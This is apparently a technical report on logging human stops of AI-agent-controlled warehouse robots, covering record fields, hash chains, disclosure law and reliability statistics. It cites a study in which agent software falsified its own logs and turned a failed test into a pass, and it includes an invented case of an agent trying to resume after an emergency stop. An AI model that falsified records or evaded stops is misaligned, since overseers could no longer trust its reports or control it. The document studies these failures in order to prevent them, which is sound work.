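| Device | The exact control, and the robot it was addressed to | Safety controller or console |
| What the person saw | Direct view or screen; for a screen, the picture shown, its age and any alerts | Console, plus the person's own account |
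| Agent's activity | The current tool call and plan, the model version, and calls written after the intervention | Robot software |
| Command | What the person asked for, when they sent it and when it arrived | Console and robot, separately |
| Safety controller's response | Inputs that changed, the stop it started, brake and torque signals, faults | Safety controller |
| Measured motion | Speed of the base and joints, distance travelled | Wheel and joint sensors, scanner |
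| End state | Position, brakes, arm, load and grip; anyone touching the robot or trapped | Sensors, and a person on site |
| Restart | Who permitted it, what they checked, times of reset, start command and first movement | Person on site, safety controller, console |

The person's identity is often the hardest field to fill, because a red button doesn't record who pressed it and the builder must not add a badge reader or login that delays the stop. Somebody can identify the person later, as long as the record marks this as a later entry. Some packers will hesitate to press the button if they expect a reprimand each time, so a staff code is better than a name in the main record, with the list matching codes to names stored elsewhere.

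The console can store which camera picture was on the screen and how old it was, which would show whether a supervisor clicked "start" while looking at a ten-second-old image. No sensor can record what the person noticed. The person's reason belongs in a separate text field, as does the agent's explanation of its behaviour, which the record should present as the agent's output and not as a finding.

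Recording the model version matters legally as well as technically. Section 1.1.9 requires evidence of changes to software installed on the machine, but the warehouse agent runs on a cloud server. If the agent's supplier updates the model, the robot's own evidence may not show the change.

Recording motion data 100 times a second would give a reading for every centimetre the robot travels at full speed. Twenty signals at four bytes each come to 8 kB per second, or about 0.7 GB a day. The robot can keep the last few minutes in memory, overwriting the oldest data, and copy the relevant part into permanent storage when someone intervenes. Thirty seconds before the event and sixty after it take up 0.7 MB. After that, one reading a second is enough until the restart, provided any movement switches the recorder back to the full rate. Video takes far more space and shows people's faces, so the builder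 should store only short clips.

It is better to keep these raw readings than only a summary such as "stopped in 0.44 s", because an investigator may later need a signal that seemed irrelevant at the time, such as the vacuum pressure in the gripper. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft notes that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

Each entry also needs an estimate of the clock error. If the scanner's signal and the supervisor's pause are recorded 30 ms apart but the two clocks may differ by 50 ms, the record can't establish which came first and should mark the order as unknown.

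A builder could keep records of ordinary stops for one year and records of software changes for five years after the latest upload. If someone is injured, the builder should keep the record until any investigation and claims have ended. Data protection law requires a reason for holding personal data that long, so the builder can delete the staff codes earlier if nobody was hurt.

### One emergency stop, written out

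The following record is invented. On 2 December 2026, robot 6 was carrying a 10 kg tote to bench 3 when a packer walking beside it pressed the red button. Times are local (UTC+1).

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | R6-2026-1202-003 | Recorder |
| Person and role | P-17, packer | Entered by shift lead L-02 at 14:11 |
| Device | Red button on robot 6; both contacts open at 14:07:31.420 | Safety controller |
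| What the person saw | Direct view: "tote tipping towards a colleague kneeling by the shelf" | P-17's statement at 14:11 |
| Supervisor | S-04 logged in; robot 6 not on screen; alert displayed at 14:07:32.1 | Console |
| Agent's activity | "goto bench 3" since 14:07:12.3; repeated at 14:07:34.6 and refused because the emergency stop was active | Robot software |
| Software | Safety configuration 3.2; robot software 8.1.4; agent model version 2026-11-18 | Robot and cloud server |
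| Command | Emergency stop | Safety controller |
| Safety controller's response | Controlled slowdown (SS1) from 14:07:31.440; all brakes closed by 31.900; torque off at 31.940; no faults | Safety controller, brake sensors |
| Measured motion | 0.98 m/s at the press; standstill at 14:07:31.860; 0.23 m travelled by wheel sensors, 0.24 m by scanner position | Wheel sensors, scanner |
| Other stop signals | Scanner zone clear until standstill; supervisor's pause sent at 14:07:38.5 | Safety controller, console |
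| End state, machine | Wheels and arm still; tote tilted, 35 cm above the floor; vacuum 58 kPa, falling 1 kPa per minute; minimum 40 kPa | Sensors |
| End state, people | Nobody hurt, trapped or under the tote | L-02, on site at 14:10 |
| Making safe | L-02 and P-17 lifted the tote off at 14:12 | L-02 |
| Restart | L-02 permitted it after checking the gripper seal and looking around and under the robot; button released at 14:16:05; S-04 sent the start command at 14:16:40; first movement at 14:16:43 | L-02, safety controller, console |
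| Clock error | Safety controller and robot computer within 5 ms; console within 40 ms | Recorder |

The supervisor's pause came more than six seconds after the wheels stopped, so it played no part in the stop. A log of only the supervisor's actions would have listed "robot 6 paused" and left out the packer.

The record includes two distances because wheel sensors can't detect sliding. The scanner measures the robot's position relative to the shelving, and a result within a centimetre of the wheel reading makes a long slide unlikely. The vacuum figures show that the stopped state was temporary. Losing 1 kPa per minute, the gripper would have reached its minimum vacuum after 18 minutes, but two people removed the tote in under five.

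The record also includes the refused "goto". Without it, an engineer wouldn't know that the agent had tried to set off again three seconds after an emergency stop, and so might not check how the agent learns about stops.

### Refused, late and failed interventions

A record of only successful stops would make human control look better than it is, so the builder has to record attempts to stop the robot as well as the results.

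**Refused interventions** include a supervisor's "start" while a packer stands in the scanner's zone and a request to move the robot while the video is frozen. The robot is right to refuse both. The entry should include the rule that blocked the command and the message the supervisor saw, since a supervisor who gets no explanation may keep clicking. The builder should treat any refusal to stop as a fault.

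A pause can be late because the person was slow, the network was slow or the scanner had already acted. Recording separate times for the alert, the click, the command's arrival and the robot's first drop in speed distinguishes these cases. Suppose the alert appears at 10:00:00.0, the supervisor clicks at 10:00:09.0 and the command arrives at 10:00:09.2. A faster network would save at most 0.2 s of the 9.2 s delay, so the builder should look at the number of robots per supervisor instead.

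Both the robot and the console must log commands, because the robot can't record a click that never reaches it. The console must then compare the two logs. It can also start a timer with each stop command and record either "standstill confirmed" or "no standstill within 2 s", which applies the European draft's idea that an expected change that doesn't happen counts as an event. If a supervisor pauses the wrong robot, the command still succeeds, so the mistake will become apparent only from a correction or the next command to the right robot. The console should make it easy to link that later entry to the mistaken command.

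**Periods without a supervisor** need their own entries, with start and end times. The console can create them from logins, missed confirmations that someone is still at the desk, and losses of the video link. Each entry should record whether any robot moved during the period, because the Machinery Regulation doesn't allow an autonomous mobile machine to operate while its supervisory function is inactive.

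These entries also affect how to interpret a low number of interventions. If supervisors never pause the robots in a warehouse during a month with 400 operating hours, the robots may have worked well. But if nobody was at the desk for 150 of those hours, or if 40 alerts went unanswered, we can infer very little about the robots from the lack of pauses.

If the recorder fails, its empty log could be mistaken for a shift in which nobody intervened. The recorder should write a short entry every minute, so that a gap is visible. If those entries stop, the robot should finish its current delivery rather than brake in the middle of an aisle, then refuse new tasks until the recorder works again.

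## Keeping the record intact and producing it when asked

The people who store an intervention record often have a stake in its contents. If the packer who pressed the red button on robot 6 had broken a wrist, the robot's builder, the warehouse company and the agent's supplier might each have favored some entries over others. An injured person, an insurer or an authority therefore needs a right to see the record and a way to check that nobody has altered it.

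### Entries changed or removed later

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.

Most systems use SHA-256, which is impractical to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule to show the mechanism. Each entry's hash is the remainder when 7 times the previous hash, plus the entry's time in milliseconds past the minute, is divided by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. For the second entry below, 7 × 513 + 31,860 = 35,451, which leaves a remainder of 556.

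| Entry from robot 6's stop | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red button pressed at 31.420 s | 513 | 513 |
| 2. Wheels still at 31.860 s, later edited to 31.560 s | 556 | 256 |
| 3. Supervisor's pause at 38.500 s | 518 | 412 |

If someone edits the second entry to make the robot seem to stop 0.3 s sooner, the entry's hash becomes 256, which doesn't match the stored hash, 556. If they change the stored hash to 256 too, the third entry's hash should become 412, which doesn't match its stored hash, 518. If they also update that one, all the hashes match, and only someone who kept a copy of the original last hash, 518, elsewhere can detect the change.

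A hash chain can reveal a later change, but not an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it. Suppose a faulty sensor or a program that falsifies data makes the recorder write 31.560 s from the start. The hashes are then 513, 256 and 412, as in the edited chain. The copy kept elsewhere is also 412, so every check passes.

(The toy rule has a weakness that SHA-256 is designed to avoid. Moving the second entry's time by exactly 0.997 s leaves the remainder at 556, so the edit would go unnoticed. Nobody has a practical way to find such a substitute for SHA-256.)

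Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, tested a real chain on 103 simulated recordings of a Unitree G1 humanoid. Li altered each recording in four separate ways: changing one entry, deleting one from the middle, swapping two neighbouring entries and duplicating one. The chain detected all 412 alterations, while a plain log that checked only whether each line was readable detected none.

However, a chain is still valid when its last entries are missing. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the loss, because 1, 2, 3 looks complete when 4 has gone. The recorder should therefore send its latest hash and entry count to another computer every minute and straight after each intervention. Entries made since the last message can still disappear without trace. Someone with different interests must also hold the copy. The integrity checks in Amazon's cloud logging service, for example, rely on trusting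 Amazon, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says this assumption fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. For the warehouse robot, the builder and the warehouse company could each hold a copy.

**Digital signatures** show that whoever wrote an entry had a particular secret key. If that key is on the robot, an intruder who copies it can sign false entries. Some systems replace the key after each entry and destroy the old one, so a later intruder can't rewrite earlier entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces this idea to 1999 and notes that it requires careful key management.

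### Wrong clocks and interrupted entries

A clock with a typical quartz crystal can drift by about 20 parts per million, or 72 ms in an hour without correction. That is enough to reverse the apparent order of a scanner signal and a supervisor's pause. Computers on a network can correct their clocks against a shared source, using the Network Time Protocol or the more precise Precision Time Protocol. But a correction can move a clock backwards, so that a later event is recorded with an earlier time. Each entry should therefore include a counter that only goes up, as well as the time of day. Where the order of two signals matters, the builder can connect both to the recorder so that one clock times their arrival.

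To get a trusted timestamp, the recorder sends a hash of the entry to an outside service, which returns it with the time and its own signature. This proves that the entry existed by then, but not that the event happened at the time given in the entry. If someone makes up an entry at 14:20 about a stop at 14:07, the service will still sign it with the time 14:20. Requesting a timestamp straight after each intervention leaves less time to make up a false entry.

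Stopping the robot can also cut the record short, because the red button switches off the recorder too if it shares a power supply with the motors. The recorder therefore needs a separate supply and a small battery. If it draws 5 W, recording for 60 seconds after the stop and taking another 30 to save the data uses 450 J, or 0.125 watt-hours, far less than a phone battery holds. *Robot Accident Investigation* also recommends a rugged housing that survives the accident, like those of aircraft recorders.

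The recorder should save the button press to permanent storage at once, then add the motion data, and mark the record complete only at the end. If it waits to save everything together, a power failure can destroy the whole record. Slow storage creates the same risk, because unsaved messages pile up in working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. This backlog occurred in tests for *ros2probe* (2026), a tool that records robot messages, when the memory card of a small computer on a mobile robot could not keep up.

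After a crash, the recorder should keep any half-written entry and add a new one that marks the gap. Li's prototype has no procedure for this. Marking the gap doesn't show whether the battery failed or someone cut the power.

### A recorder outside the agent's control

False entries are easiest to make when the agent's own software writes the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with software agents that fix code. They made the program that runs one agent falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half and inventing a sentence in the others. Every falsified record passed the program's own hash-chain check. A separate log kept outside the program exposed all 28.

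Software can also leave gaps in the record when nobody has tampered with it. An unmodified program called SWE-agent failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Even careful reading often misses alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, their best AI reader noticed about half of the changes and rarely flagged an intact record as altered, while a human panel noticed 37% of the changes.

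In one of their experiments, the program changed a failed test into a passed one before the result reached the model or the record, so a log of the model's messages also showed a pass. A separate log of what the computer had run revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. On the warehouse robot, the equivalent is a recorder that reads the safety controller and the wheel sensors directly. Its data would contradict the agent's report if the agent reported "stopped" while the wheels were turning.

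Someone can still compromise the second log, and a sensor can be wrong. Dai and colleagues also tested only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. But the need for a second source also follows from a proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which carries over to the warehouse. Suppose the builder claims that a supervisor approved every arm movement in November, and the agent's log lists 300 movements, each with an approval. The log would look the same if the agent had made a 301st movement without approval and left it out, so nobody can confirm the claim from that log alone. One movement in the recorder's data with no approval in a complete approval log is enough to disprove it.

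**Where the recorder sits** matters as much as who controls it. Because nothing may impede a stop, the wire from the red button must not pass through the recorder. The safety controller can send a copy of its signals through a separate, electrically isolated output, so a short circuit in the recorder doesn't affect the stop. *ros2probe* applies a similar principle to software. Most recording tools for ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, make the robot's programs send each message a second time, whereas *ros2probe* copies the messages from network traffic.

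*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* also keeps its proposed monitor out of any part of the system that has to react, because the monitor responds too slowly. It warns that taking reference values while the machine is still starting up may disable one of the monitor's checks and leave a record that appears normal. Builders can test for the first problem by filling the recorder's memory, unplugging it and shorting its inputs while the robot is driving, and confirming that the stopping distance stays the same. They can test for the second by making a stop of known length and checking whether the recorder measures it correctly.

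### Shared logins

If three supervisors use the login S-04, the entry "S-04 sent pause" shows which screen the command came from but not which supervisor sent it. Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails but the mail server's log lists four. Because people could also use the agent's account, the records cannot be used to tell whether the agent or a person sent the fourth.

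Each supervisor should have a personal badge or security key, and the console should lock when the supervisor leaves. Someone can still lend a badge or use an unlocked screen, so the record shows which credential was used but can't prove who used it. The lock must never block a stop. Anyone should be able to pause a robot from a locked screen without logging in, and the pause should be recorded as "person unknown, console 2". Starting a robot should require a login.

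Approvals need a further safeguard. Zhao distinguishes between a click that the agent's own interface records and a permission that a separate server issues for one exact action. Neither shows what the supervisor understood, but with the permission, a supervisor who approves "place tote on bench 3" has not also approved bench 4 or a higher speed.

### The draft format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it. The second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Competing drafts include *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), which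 gives the records to an independent custodian.

In Sharif's format, each entry includes the agent's identity and software version, the time, the type of action, the outcome and the previous entry's hash. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. An entry must indicate whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. This matters for refusals, because an entry made afterwards can't prove that a check came first. An optional "human_override" field holds the action the agent would have taken, a reason and a code for the person.

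The format is better suited to recording the warehouse agent's tool calls than its robot's stops. All seven action types describe what the agent does, so the only obvious way to record a packer pressing the red button is as a "pause" in the agent's life cycle. The format also has no standard fields for wheel speed or load. It stores tool parameters only as hashes, so an investigator who wants to know what speed the agent requested needs a second store with the actual values.

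For high-risk systems, the draft also requires a log entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. A "goto" command can wait a few milliseconds while the entry is written, but a stop command must not. The draft suggests several recorders, including a gateway that writes each entry before forwarding the request. A supervisor's pause command must not go through such a gateway, because a full disk could delay it.

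Sharif's draft needs two corrections on the law. It gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, although the EU had postponed them the month before, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard, as a standard on life-cycle processes.

RCAN is a communication protocol for robots. Under its *§16 AI Accountability*, audit entries can include the AI model behind a command, the model's stated confidence and how long it took to respond. A builder can require a person to authorise certain commands, and RCAN then logs the authorisation with the command. But a builder can also let the command go ahead if nobody answers in time. The log marks the missing approval, and anyone counting approved commands should leave these unapproved commands out.

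The published overhead figures below come from different computers and tasks, so they are only rough guides. *AuditWeave* (2026) is a software library for hash-chained records. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it. The robot's software could issue such receipts for the cloud agent's commands.

| System | What it does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
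| Sharif | Chains and signs each entry | About 2 ms per entry; 50 to 200 ms more for an outside timestamp |
| Li | Chains robot data and rechecks the whole chain before each entry | 894 ms for 50 entries, against 6 ms for a plain log; 1.7% more storage |
| *AuditWeave* | Chains entries | About 0.02 ms per entry |
| *Notarized Agents* | Signs a receipt for each call | 0.45 ms per call |
| *ros2probe* | Copies robot messages from network traffic | About 3 MB of memory, against 35 MB for the standard recorder |

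Li's method slows down as the log grows, and took 52 s for 500 entries. At that rate of growth, the 9,000 motion readings from one 90-second event would take nearly five hours. The recorder can avoid this by saving the readings as one file and adding only that file's hash to the chain.

### Who may read the record

A staff code remains personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as long as someone can match it to a name. The warehouse company needs a legal ground for recording it, and workers' consent rarely qualifies because few feel free to refuse their employer. The company must also tell workers what it records and why. Some countries add their own rules. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say in introducing equipment that can monitor employees.

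The main temptation is to reuse the record to manage staff. A company could easily turn a log of stops into a ranking of packers by how often they halt a robot, or of supervisors by how quickly they respond. Fear of blame makes packers hesitate to press the stop button, so the company should prohibit this use in writing, give each reader access only to what they need, and log who opens which record.

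| Reader | What they need | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Shift lead | The event and the condition of the robot | Statistics on individual workers |
| Accident investigator | Machine data, video, statements and relevant identities | Unrelated events |
| Robot builder | Machine data, software versions and the agent's calls | Names and faces, unless a claim requires them |
| Agent's supplier | The agent's inputs and outputs | Staff codes |
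| Packer | Entries about themselves | Other people's personal data |

RCAN lets only the robot's owner and similar roles see the AI model's reasoning. But from its second conformance level up, it requires a public page that returns the full audit entry, without a login, to anyone who has the command's verification code. RCAN's example of an audit entry includes an operator's identifier, so a warehouse that followed this rule could expose who sent a robot where, and when.

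Hashing doesn't make staff data anonymous. In a warehouse with 200 employees, anyone can hash all 200 names and look for the match, although Sharif's draft describes a hash as impossible to reverse. Adding a random number to each name before hashing prevents this as long as the number stays secret.

Deletion also conflicts with a hash chain. When the GDPR requires erasure, Sharif replaces the entry with a marker that contains the original hash, and checking software accepts the break. Someone could use the same marker to hide an embarrassing stop and cite privacy as the reason. Staff can delete a name without changing the record of the stop if the list that matches staff codes to names is kept outside the chain.

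Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, only authorities checking conformity can demand the logs it requires. An insurer, an injured packer, or an employer who wants to discipline a supervisor can't use the regulation to demand them.

### When an injured person asks for the record

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured people another route by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It covers products first sold or put into use from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to products sold before then, so two identical robots can fall under different rules.

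Software counts as a product, and a digital service that a product needs to work counts as a component. The cloud agent is probably one or the other, and the robot's builder is liable for defective components that it chose to integrate. As under machinery law, a warehouse company that builds robots for its own use is a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work at all. The warehouse therefore can't claim for a wrecked conveyor. If a packer's hand is crushed, the packer can claim, and an insurer that has paid the packer may take over the claim where national law allows.

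The packer has to prove a defect, the injury and the link between them. Once the packer has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the builder to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, such as the agent's instructions, by restricting who sees them. It can also require the builder to present the data in an understandable form, so a folder of raw sensor files may not be enough. The builder can also ask for evidence from the packer.

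If the builder fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes under Article 10 that the robot was defective. The packer must still show that the defect caused the injury, although the court presumes this too if the injury is typical of such a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the case is too complex for the packer to prove even with disclosure, showing that a defect or the causal link is likely can be enough. The builder may rebut any of these presumptions.

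A builder who records nothing has little with which to rebut the other presumptions, and a court may hold the lack of a record against it under national rules of evidence. The builder could argue that it cannot disclose data that never existed, and the wording of Article 9 leaves some room for that argument. A good record can also count against the builder, for instance by showing that the base kept driving after a stop command.

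If the warehouse company holds the record and the packer sues only the builder, Article 9 doesn't let the court order the warehouse company to disclose it, because the article covers only claimants and defendants. National law may still let a court order others to disclose evidence. The purchase contract should give the builder a right to a copy after any injury. The packer generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable, so both companies should keep the record of any stop where the robot touched someone, even if nobody seemed hurt.

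It is also unclear whether a court can order disclosure of logs that a builder keeps only because of the Machinery Regulation, which reserves them "exclusively" for showing conformity to an authority. That word probably limits only why the builder must keep the logs and doesn't prevent a court from ordering their disclosure, since Article 9 makes no exception for them. A builder could still argue that it rules out every other use. Data protection law continues to apply during the case, so the builder may have to black out the names of uninvolved workers.

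Whoever receives a request should first suspend automatic deletion, then copy the whole event together with the hashes held elsewhere and the clock errors. Whoever made the request needs the original files, a readable timeline, the software to check the hash chain, and a list of everyone who has handled the copy. The same file should include statements from people who were there. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, in which investigators interviewed the injured person and the witnesses and considered their accounts alongside the robot's data. A warehouse can rehearse the procedure by picking an old stop at random every few months and asking someone who wasn't on that shift to reconstruct it.

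## What a software record proves about physical safety

An intact intervention record establishes what the robot's computers and sensors reported at the time. To determine whether the packer beside the robot was safe, an investigator has to take further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

### From a command to the end of a hazard

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What can still go wrong |
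|---|---|---|
| Someone issued a stop command | The button's signal at the safety controller, or the console's entry for a click | The message gets lost or waits in a queue |
| The robot received it | An entry that the receiving device made, with its own time | The software acknowledges the command and finishes its last "goto" |
| The drives acted on it | Motor current, torque and brake signals | A worn brake slips, or the wheels lock and slide |
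| The motion ended | Speed of the wheels and joints, checked against a measurement that doesn't use the wheels | A tote hangs over someone, or a hand is trapped |
| The hazard is gone | Arm position, grip and load, and a person on site who looks | The robot moves off again, as Cruise's taxi did |

The usual mistake is to treat evidence for an upper row as proof of a lower one. *When an AI Agent Moves a Machine, What Can the Network Prove?* (Ripka, 2026) gives an example from captured network traffic. An agent's service sends a request, an industrial device returns a status code, and 179 ms later an application reports that the machine's state has changed. The capture establishes the order of the messages and the time between them, but not that the request moved anything, because the controller, safety logic, drive and mechanics were all outside the capture. Ripka writes for a company that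 sells network analysis, so this admission is more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

Some commands never cross a network. Anthropic's Model–Hardware Standard, a research preview from August 2026, gives agents a shared interface to laboratory and factory equipment, which they can use through command-line tools and code files. A command that stays on one computer leaves no packets to capture, so an investigator who finds no "goto" command in the network traffic can't conclude that the agent didn't send one.

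Ripka suggests labelling each statement in an investigation as observed, interpreted or needing corroboration. On the warehouse robot, "both contacts opened" is an observation. "The button stopped the robot" is an interpretation, which depends on how the builder wired the button and whether another stop signal came first. "Nobody was under the tote" needs corroboration from someone who was there.

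### An emergency stop, moment by moment

Suppose a packer presses the red button while the warehouse robot is driving at 1.0 m/s. The safety controller notifies the robot software, which immediately changes its status to "stopped". The agent's log copies that status before the brakes have stopped the robot.

| Time after the press | Event | Speed | Distance travelled since the press |
|---|---|---|---|
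| 0 s | The button's contacts open | 1.0 m/s | 0 m |
| 0.04 s | The agent's log reads "stopped" | 1.0 m/s | 0.04 m |
| 0.10 s | Braking starts | 1.0 m/s | 0.10 m |
| 0.30 s | Braking is half over | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m |
| 0.50 s | The wheels are still | 0 m/s | 0.30 m |

The robot travels about 0.26 m after its log records a halt, first 0.06 m at full speed and then 0.20 m while braking.

That distance can change who gets the blame. If a colleague was kneeling 0.20 m in front of the robot when the entry appeared, the robot hit them 0.28 s after the press, while moving at about 0.55 m/s. In the agent's log, the robot stopped 0.24 s before the contact, so an investigator with only that log would conclude that the colleague had bumped into a stationary machine. The wheel-speed data would show that the robot was still moving when it hit them.

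A clock error probably doesn't explain the early "stopped" entry. The log's clock would have had to be 0.46 s slow for the entry to match the real standstill, and a well-synchronised recorder should be off by no more than a few hundredths of a second. The entry is early because "stopped" describes the state of the task software. The builder can fix this by having the software write "emergency stop active" at 0.04 s, and "stopped" only once the measured speed has stayed below 0.01 m/s for a tenth of a second, at about 0.60 s.

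### How little a run of good stops establishes

Even if the builder has fixed the log and it shows 300 stops in which the robot halted correctly every time, that doesn't prove the stop always works. If each stop fails with probability p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A robot that fails 1% of its stops would therefore still have a 4.9% chance of producing this log. By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1% per stop for 300 stops.

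A one per cent failure rate is poor for a safety stop. If people trip the scanner 20 times an hour, the robot will fail to stop once every five hours on average.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Performance level d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this takes about 3 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | 100 robots running continuously | 100 robots at 4,000 hours a year |
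|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁶ per hour (level c) | 1 million | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (level d) | 3 million | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (level e) | 30 million | 34 years | 75 years |

Even a well-built robot could fail such a trial. A scanner stop with a true rate of 2×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour is well within level d, but over 3 million hours the fleet would have a 45% chance of at least one. After one failure, the builder would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

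The operating hours also count only if someone would have noticed a failure. A welded contact in the red button has no visible effect until somebody presses the button. If staff press each button once a year, 100 robots get about 340 presses in 3.4 years. That puts an upper bound of roughly 0.9% per press on the button's failure rate, regardless of how many hours the robots have worked.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated that this kind of testing stops being practical at about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure was 114 years, even with 10,000 copies under test. The warehouse robot's target of 10⁻⁶ is less strict than their limit, so a large fleet could eventually demonstrate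 it, but only after packers had worked beside the robots for years without that proof.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs from an earlier debugging experiment and assumed that each would keep improving at the same pace until it reached that one-in-a-billion target. On that assumption, finding the last fault that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

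They do identify an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that a tester can exercise much faster than real time. An emergency stop button fits this description. A rig that pressed one every 30 seconds for 30 days would make 86,400 presses and, if all succeeded, bound the failure rate at about one in 29,000 presses. This test is worth running, but it lasts only 30 days, so it would miss a contact that corrodes during a year of disuse.

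Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill less often than human drivers do. Waymo had reported 20 million miles at the time.

### When the count doesn't carry over

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the future. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each kind of test case to come up as often as it would in real operation. If all 300 stops were made on flat, clean concrete with an empty robot, they are little evidence of how it would stop with a full tote on a dusty ramp, even if only one trip in fifty involves those conditions. They are weaker evidence still if one robot made all of them in one morning, because a brake that works at nine o'clock will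 probably work at ten.

A count of ordinary stops estimates how often the stop fails in daily use. Stopping distance should instead be measured under the worst conditions the tester can find, because those trials set the length of the scanner's zone. Combining the two kinds of trial in one total gives a number that is useful for neither purpose.

The system must also stay the same while safe hours are being counted. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a constant failure rate presupposes a finished version in unchanging conditions, whereas developers usually update autonomous vehicles during road testing. The paper considers whether a separate safety subsystem without machine learning might keep the overall rate steady while the learned parts change. For the warehouse robot, that subsystem would be the scanner and safety controller. But the paper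 also notes that when the main system changes, so does the share of its mistakes that the safety subsystem can catch. After a model update, the agent might start swinging totes over the bench, where the scanner can't detect them. The old count of safe hours would then no longer apply to the robot, even though the scanner was as reliable as before.

### What design analysis and fault tests add

A robot's stop circuit can also be partly broken when its log shows no problem. The circuit has two channels, so if a relay contact in one welds shut, the other still stops the wheels, and the recorded speeds and distances look normal. If the circuit's own checks miss the weld, the robot depends on a single relay to stop, and the next 300 successful stops won't reveal the fault.

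A tester can find this out in minutes by bridging the contact with a wire and pressing the button. The wire simulates a welded relay, so the tester doesn't have to wait decades for a real one to weld. The 2019 guide by Hauke and colleagues works through such a validation for a paper-cutting guillotine whose blade moves only while the operator holds down two buttons. The engineers first analyze the circuit diagrams, parts lists and software documents. Then they inject faults into a prototype, such as a relay that no longer switches, or a signal from one button that arrives late or not at all. The test protocol lists the safe response to each fault in advance, and the tester marks the result "passed" or "not passed".

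The guillotine's circuit is Category 4, so it has to keep the safety function working despite each injected fault, and should detect the fault by the next time the function is needed. The engineers also check the figures behind the failure-rate calculation. The valve maker claims 150 years to a dangerous failure. The engineers compare that figure with a standard value and confirm that the operating manual includes the maintenance the claim depends on.

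A builder starting now should use the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, which *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) explains in German. According to a draft from ISO (2026), the validation procedure has moved into that edition from the companion standard, ISO 13849-2, which keeps the material on safety principles and lists of faults.

Design evidence and operating evidence are stronger together than alone. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends combining them statistically. It notes that a safety subsystem can be simple enough for conventional verification, which gives an assessor some confidence before road testing begins.

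A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that reviews and fault tests justify 90% confidence that the stop's software contains no dangerous design fault. If it does contain one, the fault makes each stop fail with some unknown probability q. After 10,000 stops without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 also succeed is

(0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰⁰) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰)

A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one probably won't appear in the next 10,000 stops. The worst value of q lies between these, at about one failure in 14,000 stops, and even then the formula gives a 97% chance that the next 10,000 stops all succeed. Without the design evidence, 0.9 becomes 0 and 0.1 becomes 1, and the formula reduces to (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The 10,000 good stops then guarantee nothing about the next 10,000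 unless the assessor assumes something about q.

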